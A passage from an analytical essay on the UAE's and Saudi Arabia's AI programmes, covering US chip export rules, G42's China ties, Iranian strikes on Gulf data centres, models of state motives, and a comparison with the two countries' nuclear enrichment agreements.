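Saudi Arabia's pledge of almost $1 trillion exceeds the PIF's total assets. Humain's $3 billion investment in xAI, the clearest Saudi example in AI, is about 0.3 per cent of the pledge. The kingdom could also count purchases of weapons, aircraft and other American goods towards the pledge, but those would not help pay for the AI programme.

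The chips have also arrived more slowly than announced. Peng Xiao said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would equip the initial 200 MW of Stargate UAE. By July only a "first batch" of undisclosed size had reached G42, according to Just Security. Future imports may be harder to track, because there will be no new licence approvals to announce while G42 remains exempt.

Humain received some of its Nvidia chips in December 2025, and some government services reportedly use them. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Humain's first AMD systems were serving customers inside and outside the kingdom by the end of August. According to Just Security, demand for advanced chips in the region may be weakening, since many new deals concern the use of existing AI systems. Humain's chief executive had earlier told Semafor that all its data centres,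 including those under construction, were sold out. Deliveries alone don't show whether Humain is limited by licences or by a lack of customers.

### What happened to the ties with China

US officials were suspicious of G42 well before the chip agreements. The Senate Democrats write that Peng Xiao, who gave up his American citizenship, once ran a social media app that US intelligence identified as an Emirati spying tool. They add that he built close relations with Huawei and the genetics company BGI while at G42. The Commerce Department once considered adding G42 to its blacklist.

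The most serious allegation is that G42 provided technology that China used to improve its missiles. The Democrats take it from an October 2025 Financial Times report about American intelligence from the Biden years. They describe the technology as American, although the newspaper's headline called it "UAE technology". The difference matters because sharing American technology could have broken US export rules that might not have applied to Emirati technology. The intelligence is secret, so outsiders cannot judge how strong it is.

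G42 has mainly responded by pointing to its break with Chinese suppliers and the controls it has accepted since. Helberg told Congress in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge, the company had cut its ties with China, and that this followed thorough checks. Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of Core42, rejected "inaccurate" commentary on the July rule and argued that the change would make AI more secure. Neither statement disproves allegations about the company's earlier conduct.

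Some ties to China ended more completely than others. G42 removed Huawei's equipment from its data centres, and MBZUAI replaced the Chinese base model of K2 Think with one of its own. But G42's Chinese investments went to Lunate, an investment firm also in Abu Dhabi. The Democrats call this an attempt to hide the connection, though the transfer did separate the investments from the company that buys American chips.

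The July rule does not require the UAE as a whole to give up Chinese technology. Alibaba runs cloud data centres in Dubai, and the UAE has made no new public commitment about its relations with China or Russia, as Just Security notes. Abu Dhabi has thus separated the businesses that need American chips from those that still deal with China. This is a limited form of hedging, or keeping ties with rival great powers to avoid depending on one of them.

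Saudi Arabia hedges more openly than the UAE. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, Alibaba works there through a joint venture with Saudi partners, and Humain commissioned its newest Arabic model from MiniMax in Shanghai. Both countries are also investing in France, where MGX is planning a data centre with Mistral and Aramco has bought a stake in the quantum computing company Pasqal. Just Security interprets these investments as an effort to keep options outside both the American and Chinese systems. The investments may help with models and quantum computers, but France does not make a substitute for Nvidia's chips.

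### The Trump family's cryptocurrency company

While the governments negotiated, companies linked to Tahnoon did business with World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Donald Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The Senate Democrats cite press reports that Aryam, an investment company connected to Tahnoon, bought 49 per cent of World Liberty for $500 million four days before Trump's 2025 inauguration. Trump family companies reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and the Witkoff family received at least $31 million. Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board.

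In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would use USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin, to make a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. The issuer invests the dollars it receives and keeps the interest. At 4 per cent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year. Bloomberg estimated that the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million of that. World Liberty would earn the interest for as long as Binance held the tokens. MGX could have paid in ordinary dollars, which would not have given World Liberty this income.

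The announcement came about two weeks before the chip agreement with the UAE. The Democrats say this timing raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. They describe MGX as Tahnoon's own company, though Mubadala founded it with G42. At the February hearing, Helberg rejected the suggestion of a trade. He argued that the United States wants to export AI chips, so it is wrong to assume that the UAE could not have obtained the technology otherwise. TNW notes that no one involved has been found to have acted improperly.

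Humain received the same allowance as G42 on the same day without any reported purchase of World Liberty shares, so such a purchase was not a condition for getting 35,000 chips. The comparison is imperfect, because the PIF had put $2 billion into the investment firm of Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, in 2021. The July rule favoured only the UAE, but the UAE had also given the United States more support in the war and made larger concessions over G42. The timing of the payments justifies an investigation, but it cannot prove that they influenced policy.

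### Whether the United States got enough in return

Just Security calls the July rule a lifeline for an Emirati programme in trouble and says it is unclear what larger American security interest the rule serves. Its strongest objection is that the earlier licences limited Chinese companies' use of Emirati data centres over the internet, and those limits do not apply to chips imported without a licence. American officials also have less legal power to protect the most valuable AI models from theft when companies run them abroad.

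The opposing view is that the rule rewards an ally and ties it more closely to the United States. BIS wrote that easier access to defence goods would better equip the UAE's forces to support American interests in the region. Just Security accepts that officials may hope to strengthen US influence over a state that also deals with China, while other American partnerships in the region are under strain.

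The tie is strongest where the United States can still withdraw what it has granted. G42 has good reason to keep Chinese customers away from its chips because it must satisfy BIS again by April 2027, a deadline the UAE's armed forces don't face. Just Security also overstates the gains for state-backed companies, since the rule excludes state-owned corporations unless BIS approves them by name. But the United States weakened its position in the negotiations over G42's ownership by opening the market to the company before any American had bought control of it.

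The war has also made access to chips less valuable. Just Security calculates that building a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than building one in the United States if the war delayed the project by six months, raised construction costs other than computing equipment by 10 per cent and added yearly insurance of 0.5 per cent of the investment. An American concession that would have brought many orders in 2025 may bring fewer in 2026.

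### The chip bills in Congress

Congress may soon restore some of the controls that the administration has relaxed. In 2025 it considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American customers before those in China and other countries of concern. According to Lawfare, lawmakers dropped the bill from the annual defence law after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reports that three new bills entered the Senate's draft of this year's defence law in July 2026. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed them.

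Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed to include the bills. Both chambers still have to pass the final text, but they have passed a defence law every year for more than half a century.

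The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. Neither would stop Nvidia from selling to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The Chip Security Act would affect both countries directly, because it would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad. Nvidia has already said it will require many of its foreign cloud customers to install software that can track chips for American audits.

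The US Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* could also matter to Abu Dhabi, because it defines an allied country as one that was in BIS's Group A on 1 January 2026, six months before the UAE joined. The drafters probably did not have the UAE in mind, since they wrote the definition before BIS moved the country. If the date stays in the final law, the UAE will not count as an ally under it, whatever group BIS puts it in.

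The same bill targets Chinese AI companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres. Such a ban would close much of the gap that the July rule left in the UAE and would also apply in Saudi Arabia. Humain could still buy a model from MiniMax, but it might no longer be able to rent MiniMax its best American chips.

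## How far security and prestige also explain the programmes

A ruling family may want AI for the income, jobs and posts it brings, but also for protection from Iran or a higher rank among nations. Many decisions fit all of these motives. For instance, renting computers to American companies earns Abu Dhabi money and gives the United States something in the country to defend. A fair test of the domestic explanation has to set out what Sagan's three models predict and then check the UAE and Saudi Arabia separately, because the two have behaved differently.

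### What each model predicts

Sagan's security model covers two strategies, building a weapon and finding an armed ally. In AI, a state that fears for its security might want computers and models that no foreigner can switch off ("self-reliance" in the table), or draw American companies in so deeply that Washington has to defend it ("protection"). These strategies lead to nearly opposite treatment of foreign companies, so if a test combined them, almost any policy towards those companies would fit the security model.

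| Test | Security: self-reliance | Security: protection | Domestic politics | Prestige |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Starts or speeds up after an attack | Speeds up when American support is in doubt or on offer | Follows successions, reform plans and pressure on the budget | Comes early, to be first, or soon after a rival's launch |
| Own models or rented-out computers | Builds its own models on its own computers | Rents computers to American companies | Chooses whatever brings income, jobs and posts | Builds its own models and launches them as records |
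| Military use | Central from the start | Shared with American forces | Mostly policing at home | Little, since secret systems impress nobody |
| Foreign control | Refuses it | Accepts American control and drops Chinese suppliers | Accepts conditions but keeps ownership | Accepts it if the product carries the country's name |
| Reaction to attack | Moves to hidden sites under national control | Seeks closer ties with Washington | Keeps building while money and tenants last | Keeps building in plain sight |

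The timing of the AI programmes in Saudi Arabia and the UAE weakens the case that self-reliance was the motive. Iran has worried both countries since its revolution in 1979, so the threat alone cannot explain why the programmes began between 2017 and 2019. Nor did the programmes follow particular attacks. King Salman created SDAIA, the Saudi data and AI authority, two weeks before drones and missiles hit the Abqaiq oil plant in September 2019, an attack the United States blamed on Iran. G42 had already moved into data centres when Yemen's Houthi movement, an ally of Iran, struck Abu Dhabi in January 2022.

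### Whether AI buys American protection

Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations accepts that the Gulf states need to diversify their economies, but argues in the *Foreign Policy* article *For the Gulf States, Investment in AI Is Partly About U.S. Protection* (Cook, 2026) that they also invest in AI to secure American protection. He calls AI "the mother of all insurance policies". In his account, American leaders believe that they must beat China in AI, so the United States will have to defend Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar, even without a formal guarantee, if they become critical partners of companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

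Cook's precedent is Al Udeid, an air base that Qatar built in the 1990s to attract American forces. The emir had recently overthrown his father and survived an attempted counter-coup, and Saudi troops had overrun a Qatari border post a few years earlier. The United States began using the base after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and by 2003 it had moved most of its forces there from Saudi Arabia. Cook argues that after that, neither angry relatives nor neighbouring states were likely to threaten the emir. The base therefore served a domestic purpose as much as a security one.

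Cook's article appeared five days before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. He wrote that no rival would "mess with" the Gulf states while Washington had an interest in preserving their leaders. Within a week, Iran had struck American-owned data centres in the UAE. Al Udeid, the American air base in Qatar, had also failed to deter earlier attacks on the country. Iran fired missiles at the base in June 2025, and Israel bombed Hamas officials in Doha that September.

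Qatar did, however, receive a security commitment after it was attacked. In October 2025 Trump signed an order that treats an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to American security. But the United States could replace a data centre more easily than Al Udeid, the base from which it commands wars. Alexander cites an estimate that the United States had about 15 GW of AI computing capacity at the start of 2026 and will have 50 GW by 2028. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi equals 1.3 per cent of the 2026 figure, and the whole 5 GW campus would equal a tenth of the 2028 figure. American companies would miss that capacity, but they could build it elsewhere.

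Kuwait and Bahrain both host American bases but have only modest AI programmes. *Iran's Forces Attack Bahrain and Kuwait* (Choukeir, Abdallah and Elwelly, 2026) reports that Iran attacked them too, after American forces bombed its south and west in July. Iran evidently did not need an AI campus as a target, and the United States had forces to protect in all these countries with or without AI campuses. The UAE's AI programme has so far gained more from military cooperation than it has contributed to the country's defence, since the American rule of July 2026 eased chip exports partly in return for Emirati help against Iran.

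Cook also thinks Gulf rulers can keep their ties with China while enjoying American protection. Saudi Arabia has done so, but Abu Dhabi had to remove Chinese equipment from its main AI company. The kingdom has other ways to buy protection. During the May 2025 visit that launched the chip deals, it agreed to a $142 billion package of American arms, according to *Silicon Sandstorms* (2025), a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI. The arms package is 47 times the size of Humain's investment in xAI.

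### Military and intelligence users

Emirati AI has military users, though nobody outside the government knows how much of the computing power they use. Space42, formed in 2024 when G42 merged its mapping business with a satellite operator, runs radar satellites and supplies communications to the Emirati government. Some of TII's research also has military uses. The Straits Times reports that any sites officials build inside mountains would hold the most sensitive data, such as the military's, so the armed forces are likely to use at least part of the new network.

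The order of events suggests that military use was not the main purpose. Officials began reviewing the plans only after Iran started firing at the Gulf states. A programme designed for war would have had protected sites from the start, and probably would not have reserved most of its capacity for foreign companies.

Two people told Reuters that the campus site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, not in the industrial zone near Abu Dhabi's main port where Alexander, working from public information, thought it would stand. The base hosts American troops, and Iran targeted it during the war. Planners may have wanted to be close to American air defences, or they may simply have found enough empty land there, but the base is also one of the most likely targets in the country.

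There is less evidence that security motives drive the Saudi programme. SDAIA absorbed a database centre from the security apparatus, but Humain's announced customers are companies and civilian bodies. A military that wanted a language model it could trust would also be unlikely to order one from Shanghai, as Humain did. Armed forces keep such contracts secret, so the lack of evidence does not rule out military use. RUSI warned before the war that Gulf states could use advanced chips for surveillance, military AI and influence operations. That warning was about capability, and it applies to both countries.

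### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Early on 1 March 2026, the day after the war began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE. Another landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*, quotes the company's account of structural damage, lost power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

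AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones, housed in separate buildings within 100 kilometres of each other. If one data centre fails, others take over its work, usually without customers noticing. AWS designed this system on the assumption that several sites would not fail at once. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes knocked out two of the three Emirati zones. Customers lost access to rented virtual machines, file storage and databases. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports disruption to banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software. It adds that the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS.

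Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the attack and said they had targeted Amazon for supporting the American military. The sites provided ordinary cloud services and were not part of G42's programme. But in April Iran's armed forces also threatened Stargate UAE, in a video captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight" that showed a map of its supposed location.

The damage lasted much longer than the first reports suggested. Drone attacks disrupted AWS in Bahrain again later in March (Arab News, *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, 2026), and cruise missiles hit the site months afterwards. On 15 September AWS admitted that it could not restore data stored only in one of its Emirati zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) describes the whole Bahrain region as effectively offline. By then most customers had resumed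 work in other regions from backups or surviving copies.

Those recoveries expose a weakness in the case for self-reliance. Kevin Allison of the consultancy Minerva Technology Futures points out in *Tech and AI sovereignty in focus* (Combs, 2026) that a company with data centres around the world can move its work elsewhere if one burns, while a government that keeps everything at home cannot. Jared Mondschein of the RAND Corporation recalls that before the war, experts worried about who might gain access to a data centre and rarely about missiles. He thinks private data centres in the United States would be hard to defend too. A government whose main fear was Iran would therefore want copies of its most important systems abroad, whereas a sovereign cloud keeps them at home.

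### What builders, insurers and governments did next

The UAE kept building the campus but changed its design. The Straits Times reports that planners are adding interceptors against drones and missiles, electronic jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. The first phase is to stay where it is, with some of these changes. The government is treating other valuable infrastructure in the same way. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that parts of Dubai's new main airport may also go below ground. Hardening the campus therefore does not prove that AI is a security programme.

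The clearest prices for war insurance come from shipping. In June, premiums for ships using the Strait of Hormuz were near record highs, and Chubb, AIG and Berkshire Hathaway backed a $40 billion American facility to share insurers' losses, as Recamara (2026) reports in *War-risk insurance braces for prolonged elevated premiums as Hormuz ceasefire buckles*. Insurance costs also rose on Saudi Arabia's west coast, where Humain's Oxagon site lies. The cost of insuring a tanker from the kingdom's main Red Sea port tripled within weeks in September, according to Saul (2026) in *Saudi Oil Export Strategy Hits New Hurdle*.

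A data centre owner could probably afford both insurance and stronger walls. Just Security assumed a yearly premium of 0.5 per cent of the investment. For a fully equipped gigawatt costing $44 billion, that is $220 million, or 5 per cent of the $4.4 billion that such a site might keep in the country each year. Even if the premium tripled, as the tanker rate did, it would be 15 per cent of that sum. Just Security also allowed for construction costs to rise by 10 per cent, which would add $1.4 billion per gigawatt, or less than $100 million a year over 15 years.

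Losing tenants would cost far more. AWS is replacing its damaged equipment, but has told customers to move their data out of the region and given no date for a full recovery. Combs (2026), in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*, reports that speakers at a June forum expected major companies not to "walk away" from the Gulf. OpenAI has been slower to commit than the launch of Stargate UAE implied. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had still not signed a lease by September 2026, though officials expected it to take a fifth of the campus. OpenAI told Reuters that month that it was making "good progress".

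### Why construction continued

Finishing the first 200 MW reveals little about motives, because G42 had spent much of the money before the war and any owner would complete a nearly finished building that could still earn rent. The next 800 MW is a better test, and Telecompaper reports that Khazna is already mobilising for it. If Khazna builds that capacity without a signed tenant, profit will become a weak explanation, especially as the war has reduced the likely returns.

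The rulers have a good domestic political reason to keep building. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, told Reuters that the war was an "economic earthquake" for states that had long marketed themselves as safe havens. Safety is part of what the rulers promise their citizens, and most of the UAE's residents are foreigners who can leave. If work stopped on a half-built campus, they and their employers would conclude that the government expected more attacks. But a ruler who wanted American protection would also keep building, because Washington would have no reason to protect an abandoned campus.

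Saudi Arabia provides cleaner evidence, because it started new work during the war. Humain and DataVolt began building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, as MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported on 1 September. Later that month Humain chose a contractor for the infrastructure of a 6 GW campus, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). Between the two announcements, *New Attacks in Hormuz and Saudi Test Nerves* (Ghobari and Abdallah, 2026) reported new strikes on the kingdom and an attack on one of its oil pipelines.

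Two details weaken this evidence. The contractor has joined at the planning stage, so Humain can still withdraw cheaply. Nebius also became the first customer at Oxagon in October (Arab News, *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*, 2026). Humain may therefore be building for ordinary commercial reasons. Fear of Iran is the least likely reason, because no announced feature of either site would help defend the kingdom.

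### Firsts, rankings and the rivalry between the two capitals

The UAE can claim the world's first AI minister and, in MBZUAI, the first graduate university devoted to AI. Alexander recalls that some people mocked the minister's appointment as premature. Saudi Arabia made prestige an official goal when it set a target of ranking among the top 15 countries in AI. RUSI describes a wider ambition to become global hubs that shape the rules for AI and gain influence abroad.

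The programmes also spread from state to state much as Sagan's norms model predicts. Abu Dhabi founded MGX in 2024, Saudi Arabia launched Humain in May 2025, and Qatar set up an AI company, Qai, in December 2025. The six Gulf monarchies have worked together in aviation, shipping and petrochemicals, but Alexander finds no sign of a joint AI project. Soliman has proposed shared computers and investment funds. Separate Arabic models are especially wasteful because every developer has to collect the same scarce text.

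Rivalry between Abu Dhabi and Riyadh probably accounts for some of the waste. The two governments are in open dispute over Yemen and other matters, and the UAE has left OPEC, the oil exporters' group in which Saudi Arabia has the most influence. Humain's target of over 6 GW is slightly higher than Abu Dhabi's 5 GW, though this may be a coincidence. The two states also want the same tenants and engineers, so they would compete even if neither cared about its rank. Since 2024 Saudi Arabia has generally refused government contracts to foreign companies whose regional headquarters are elsewhere, a rule aimed largely at firms based in Dubai.

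Prestige explains the models better than it explains the data centres. Training the K2 Horizon models cost a tiny fraction of what Stargate UAE will, and it gave the UAE a record to announce. A government that wanted only prestige could have stopped there. Officials are also considering spreading the campus over several sites, which would end Abu Dhabi's claim to the largest AI campus outside the United States, so something else must matter more to them than that claim.

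Even when the aim is prestige, the audience may be domestic, as it was for the UAE's first place in the trust index. A foreign ranking or a record-breaking model can then also help legitimise the regime.

### How the two countries score

In the next table, a score of 2 means the evidence matches the prediction, 1 means it partly matches, and 0 means it contradicts the prediction or is missing.

| Country and explanation | Timing | Models or rental | Military use | Foreign control | Reaction to attack | Total |
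|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE: self-reliance | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| UAE: protection | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| UAE: domestic politics | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| UAE: prestige | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Saudi Arabia: self-reliance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Saudi Arabia: protection | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Saudi Arabia: domestic politics | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Saudi Arabia: prestige | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

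Saudi Arabia's programme seems to be driven mainly by domestic aims, with prestige also playing a large part. It began after Mohammed bin Salman had taken control and grew while the budget was under strain. Humain, which remains state-owned, asks the companies it invests in to bring work to the kingdom. It has also put its own name on a model built by a Chinese company.

The protection strategy explains the UAE's AI programme slightly better than domestic politics does, mainly because the UAE has accepted so much American control. A ruling family interested only in posts and contracts would resist the idea of an American majority in G42.

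That result is fragile. Abu Dhabi may have accepted American terms only because it could not get the chips otherwise, in which case its choices about rental and foreign control are not evidence that it wanted protection. Without those two tests, protection and domestic politics tie at 4 points each for the UAE, while domestic politics still leads in Saudi Arabia, with 5 points to 4 for prestige. The premise that domestic politics explains the programmes therefore holds fairly well for Saudi Arabia and only in part for the UAE. Self-reliance scores poorly in both, so neither country resembles a state that builds nuclear weapons because it trusts nobody else to defend it.

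### One prince, several motives

Sagan could separate motives in India because scientists, politicians and generals disagreed, and historians could later compare what each had wanted. In Abu Dhabi, Tahnoon bin Zayed oversees both security and AI investment, so no defence ministry has to argue with an investment fund over the campus, and there is no record of a dispute to show which motive prevailed. A new patron might not make the motives clearer, because Crown Prince Khaled, the most likely successor, once ran the State Security Department.

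Security and investment roles are easier to tell apart in Riyadh. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's brother Khalid is defence minister, while the people who manage the PIF and Humain come from finance and business. Only the crown prince oversees both areas. This division supports the domestic reading a little, since the defence ministry would probably have a visible part in a programme meant mainly for defence.

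The war has made security a more important motive for the UAE. Tahnoon reportedly went straight to the White House for better access to chips after the fighting began, and officials are now planning bunkers for military data. Part of this change is about protecting the investment rather than changing its purpose. Who gets the new capacity would show whether the purpose has changed. Self-reliance will have become a bigger goal if the mountain sites mostly serve Emirati ministries and forces, running models that the UAE controls. If American companies remain the main tenants, Abu Dhabi is still selling computing power and hoping for protection.

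Saudi Arabia's mix of motives has hardly changed. Humain announced its Chinese-built model in the middle of the war, while it still needed American licences for its chips. A government that had come to see AI chiefly as a way to secure American protection would have avoided a Chinese-built model, or at least kept quiet about it.

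## Whether domestic motives make a state easier to bargain with

A ruler who wants AI can try to build a programme with chips and models that no foreign government can cut off, or he can import chips and accept the supplier's conditions. Imported chips can still bring him income and jobs, but they offer little protection against an enemy, because the supplier could withhold them in a crisis.

### The least a ruler would accept

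Let D be the ruler's domestic gain from an independent programme, S the security he gains from it, and c the cost of building it. An independent programme is then worth

D + S − c

A programme that depends on foreign chips still supplies a share of the domestic gain, s, which lies between 0 and 1. The supplier adds an outside offer, T, such as investment, arms or military protection. Its conditions cost the ruler k. The dependent programme is worth

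sD + T − k

The ruler accepts the foreign chips if the second sum is at least as large as the first, which means that

T ≥ (1 − s)D + S − c + k

The offer has to compensate the ruler for the domestic benefits he loses, the security he gives up and the burden of the conditions, minus what he saves by not building alone. The numbers below are invented, with c = 8 and k = 2 in every row.

| Ruler | D | S | s | Value of independence | Least acceptable T |
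|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants benefits at home that foreign chips can supply | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 3 | −4 |
| Fears an enemy | 2 | 12 | 0.9 | 6 | 6.2 |
| Wants benefits at home that come from independence itself | 10 | 1 | 0.3 | 3 | 2 |

A negative T means the ruler would pay for the deal, for example by investing in the supplier's country. The ruler in the top row would pay as much as 4 units, while the fearful ruler would need to receive 6.2 units to agree.

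The bottom row describes a ruler whose people admire the programme because it is their own. Foreign chips give him only 30 per cent of the domestic gain, so he asks for a payment of 2 units even though he has almost no fear of an enemy. With D = 10 and S = 1, a ruler accepts without payment only if this share, s, is at least 0.5. The argument therefore depends as much on what the domestic audience values as on whether the motive is domestic.

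s seems to be high for most of what the Gulf rulers want. Abu Dhabi can collect rent from American tenants, and Humain was willing to put its name on a model built in Shanghai. MBZUAI's decision to replace a Chinese base model with its own suggests that some of the prestige requires independence. But training such models costs so little compared with a data centre that the United States can leave that part of the programme alone.

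### Cost, protection and bluffing

Neither Gulf state can make advanced chips, so for them c is far higher than 8. If c were 20, independence would have negative value for all three rulers, and each would compare the American offer with having no programme. The fearful ruler would then settle for 0.2 instead of 6.2, and the ruler in the top row would give up as much as 7. A frightened state that cannot make its own chips is therefore almost as willing to import them as a confident one. Gulf concessions over chips may show only that the rulers had no alternative.

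The formula also counts only the security that comes from independence as S. But a frightened ruler may prefer the protection of a strong ally, which the supplier can offer as part of T. The UAE partly fits this description, since the wish for American protection explains its AI programme at least as well as domestic politics does. Contrary to what the argument assumes, fear makes such a state easy for the United States to bargain with, though protecting it may mean fighting a war.

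A ruler who is willing to accept poor terms does not necessarily get them. If the United States would pay up to 3 units and the ruler would pay up to 4, any T between −4 and 3 suits both sides, and the result depends on their patience and on how badly each needs an agreement. The ruler does better if he hides how much he would pay. Because the supplier cannot observe S or s directly, the ruler can exaggerate the threat from his neighbours or insist that national pride rules out compromise.

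### How the UAE gave up uranium enrichment

Civil nuclear power offers a test, because both Gulf states wanted it and the United States asked both for the same concession. Reactors need fuel enriched in the isotope uranium-235, and the centrifuges that enrich uranium can also produce material for a bomb. Reprocessing spent fuel yields plutonium, which can be used in reactor fuel or in a bomb. The United States therefore tries to persuade its partners to buy their fuel abroad.

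Abu Dhabi's reasons for wanting reactors were mostly domestic. A 2010 Congressional Research Service report, *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*, describes an official forecast that the country would need 40 GW of generating capacity by 2020, up from 16 GW. Luomi, who studied the emirate's energy projects at the time, concluded that they served economic diversification, energy security and political legitimacy, all of which helped preserve the rentier bargain. The researcher Nour Eid told DW that the UAE cared more about the prestige of being the first Arab state with nuclear power than about military uses.

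The UAE government renounced uranium enrichment in a policy paper of April 2008, before it had negotiated a full agreement with Washington. It cited the poor economics of making its own fuel and international concern about weapons. It wrote the ban into national law in October 2009. The agreement with the United States, which took effect that December, repeats the ban in Article 7. A witness told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2009) that the United States could end the deal and demand its nuclear material back if the UAE broke the terms.

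This case is close to the top row of the table. Imported fuel produces the same electricity as domestic fuel, so s was near 1, and the UAE offered the concession for little in return. It even gave $10 million towards an international fuel bank for countries that do not enrich. It also did not have to buy American reactors. It let French, American-Japanese and South Korean bidders compete, and chose the Korea Electric Power Corporation, whose government's export bank agreed to lend $10 billion. In 2020 the UAE became the first Arab country to load fuel into a nuclear power plant, according to Al-Monitor (2020).

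When the UAE made this choice, its concerns included Iran's nuclear intentions and a dispute with Iran over three islands, according to Luomi. But a small enrichment plant would have given it little protection against Iran, and a quarrel with Washington over the plant could have done it serious harm.

### Saudi Arabia's long refusal

Saudi Arabia began from a similar position. In 2008 it signed a non-binding memorandum with the United States saying it intended to rely on the international fuel market instead of enriching uranium, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026). By 2019 the energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, wanted "the full cycle", from mining uranium to enriching and using it. Negotiations under three American presidents stalled over enrichment and the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets the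 International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) look for undeclared nuclear sites.

Saudi Arabia's security motive is much more explicit than the UAE's. Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible". *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that the United States may now be supporting a strategy of keeping the weapons option open.

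The United States and Saudi Arabia signed an agreement in July 2026 that gives Riyadh much of what it had held out for. The Arms Control Association's critical analysis, *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), sets out the terms. The two governments will spend two years jointly studying whether enrichment in the kingdom makes sense. If both then agree in writing, a plant using American technology could enrich uranium to 5 per cent, and to 20 per cent after another study. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, which is about 90 per cent. Saudi Arabia does not have to adopt the Additional Protocol. The IAEA will get extra access to sites where the two countries work together, but probably not to any that the kingdom develops alone.

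In exchange, American companies get a favoured position in the Saudi nuclear market. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, calls this the most novel part of the deal, but notes that the public text does not specify how far or for how long the commitment binds the kingdom. She also thinks the study may only postpone the argument. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, has said there is no near-term reason for enrichment in a country without a reactor.

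The administration sent the agreement to Congress in August. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) reported on 3 December that the agreement should take effect later that month. Democrats won both chambers in November and could still hinder its implementation from January.

### What the comparison supports

The two nuclear agreements are consistent with the argument, but motives may not be the only reason their terms differ. The United Arab Emirates, whose motives were mainly domestic, gave up enrichment early and for little in return. Saudi Arabia, which linked its plans to Iran, refused for more than a decade and got better terms. The agreements are 17 years apart, and US aims had changed by the second. In 2026 the United States wanted to revive its own reactor industry and keep out Russia and China, whose state companies had bid for the Saudi reactors. Saudi Arabia also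 has uranium deposits that it hopes to use, although a joint report by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency judged some of them "severely uneconomic" to mine.

The bargaining over AI chips fits this argument less well. Abu Dhabi conceded more than Riyadh, although domestic politics explains the Saudi AI programme better than the Emirati one. Abu Dhabi removed Huawei's equipment, accepted American monitoring and discussed selling most of G42 to Americans, while Saudi Arabia's Humain stayed in state hands and kept a Chinese partner. The UAE has been the more accommodating state over both technologies, which suggests that its reliance on the United States matters more than its motives for either programme. It is also possible that Washington asked Riyadh for less.

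Comparing the two technologies within Saudi Arabia removes some of these differences. The crown prince would not renounce enrichment, but he has accepted security and reporting conditions on Nvidia's chips. If Iran built a bomb, an independent enrichment plant would bring him closer to having one too, whereas an independent data centre would do little to deter Iran. This supports the idea that a security motive makes a ruler hold out. But Saudi Arabia had no practical way of making advanced chips itself, so part of the difference comes from c rather than S.

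The war could also change the ruler's calculation on AI. The Atlantic Council's *With a Saudi deal, the US begins ‘Plan C’ for nonproliferation* predicts that leaders whose countries Iran attacked this year will think more about having their own nuclear deterrent. If they came to think of computing power in the same way, S would rise. In the top row of the table, the ruler accepts without payment until S passes 5, after which the United States has to offer him something.

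### Pakistan and China

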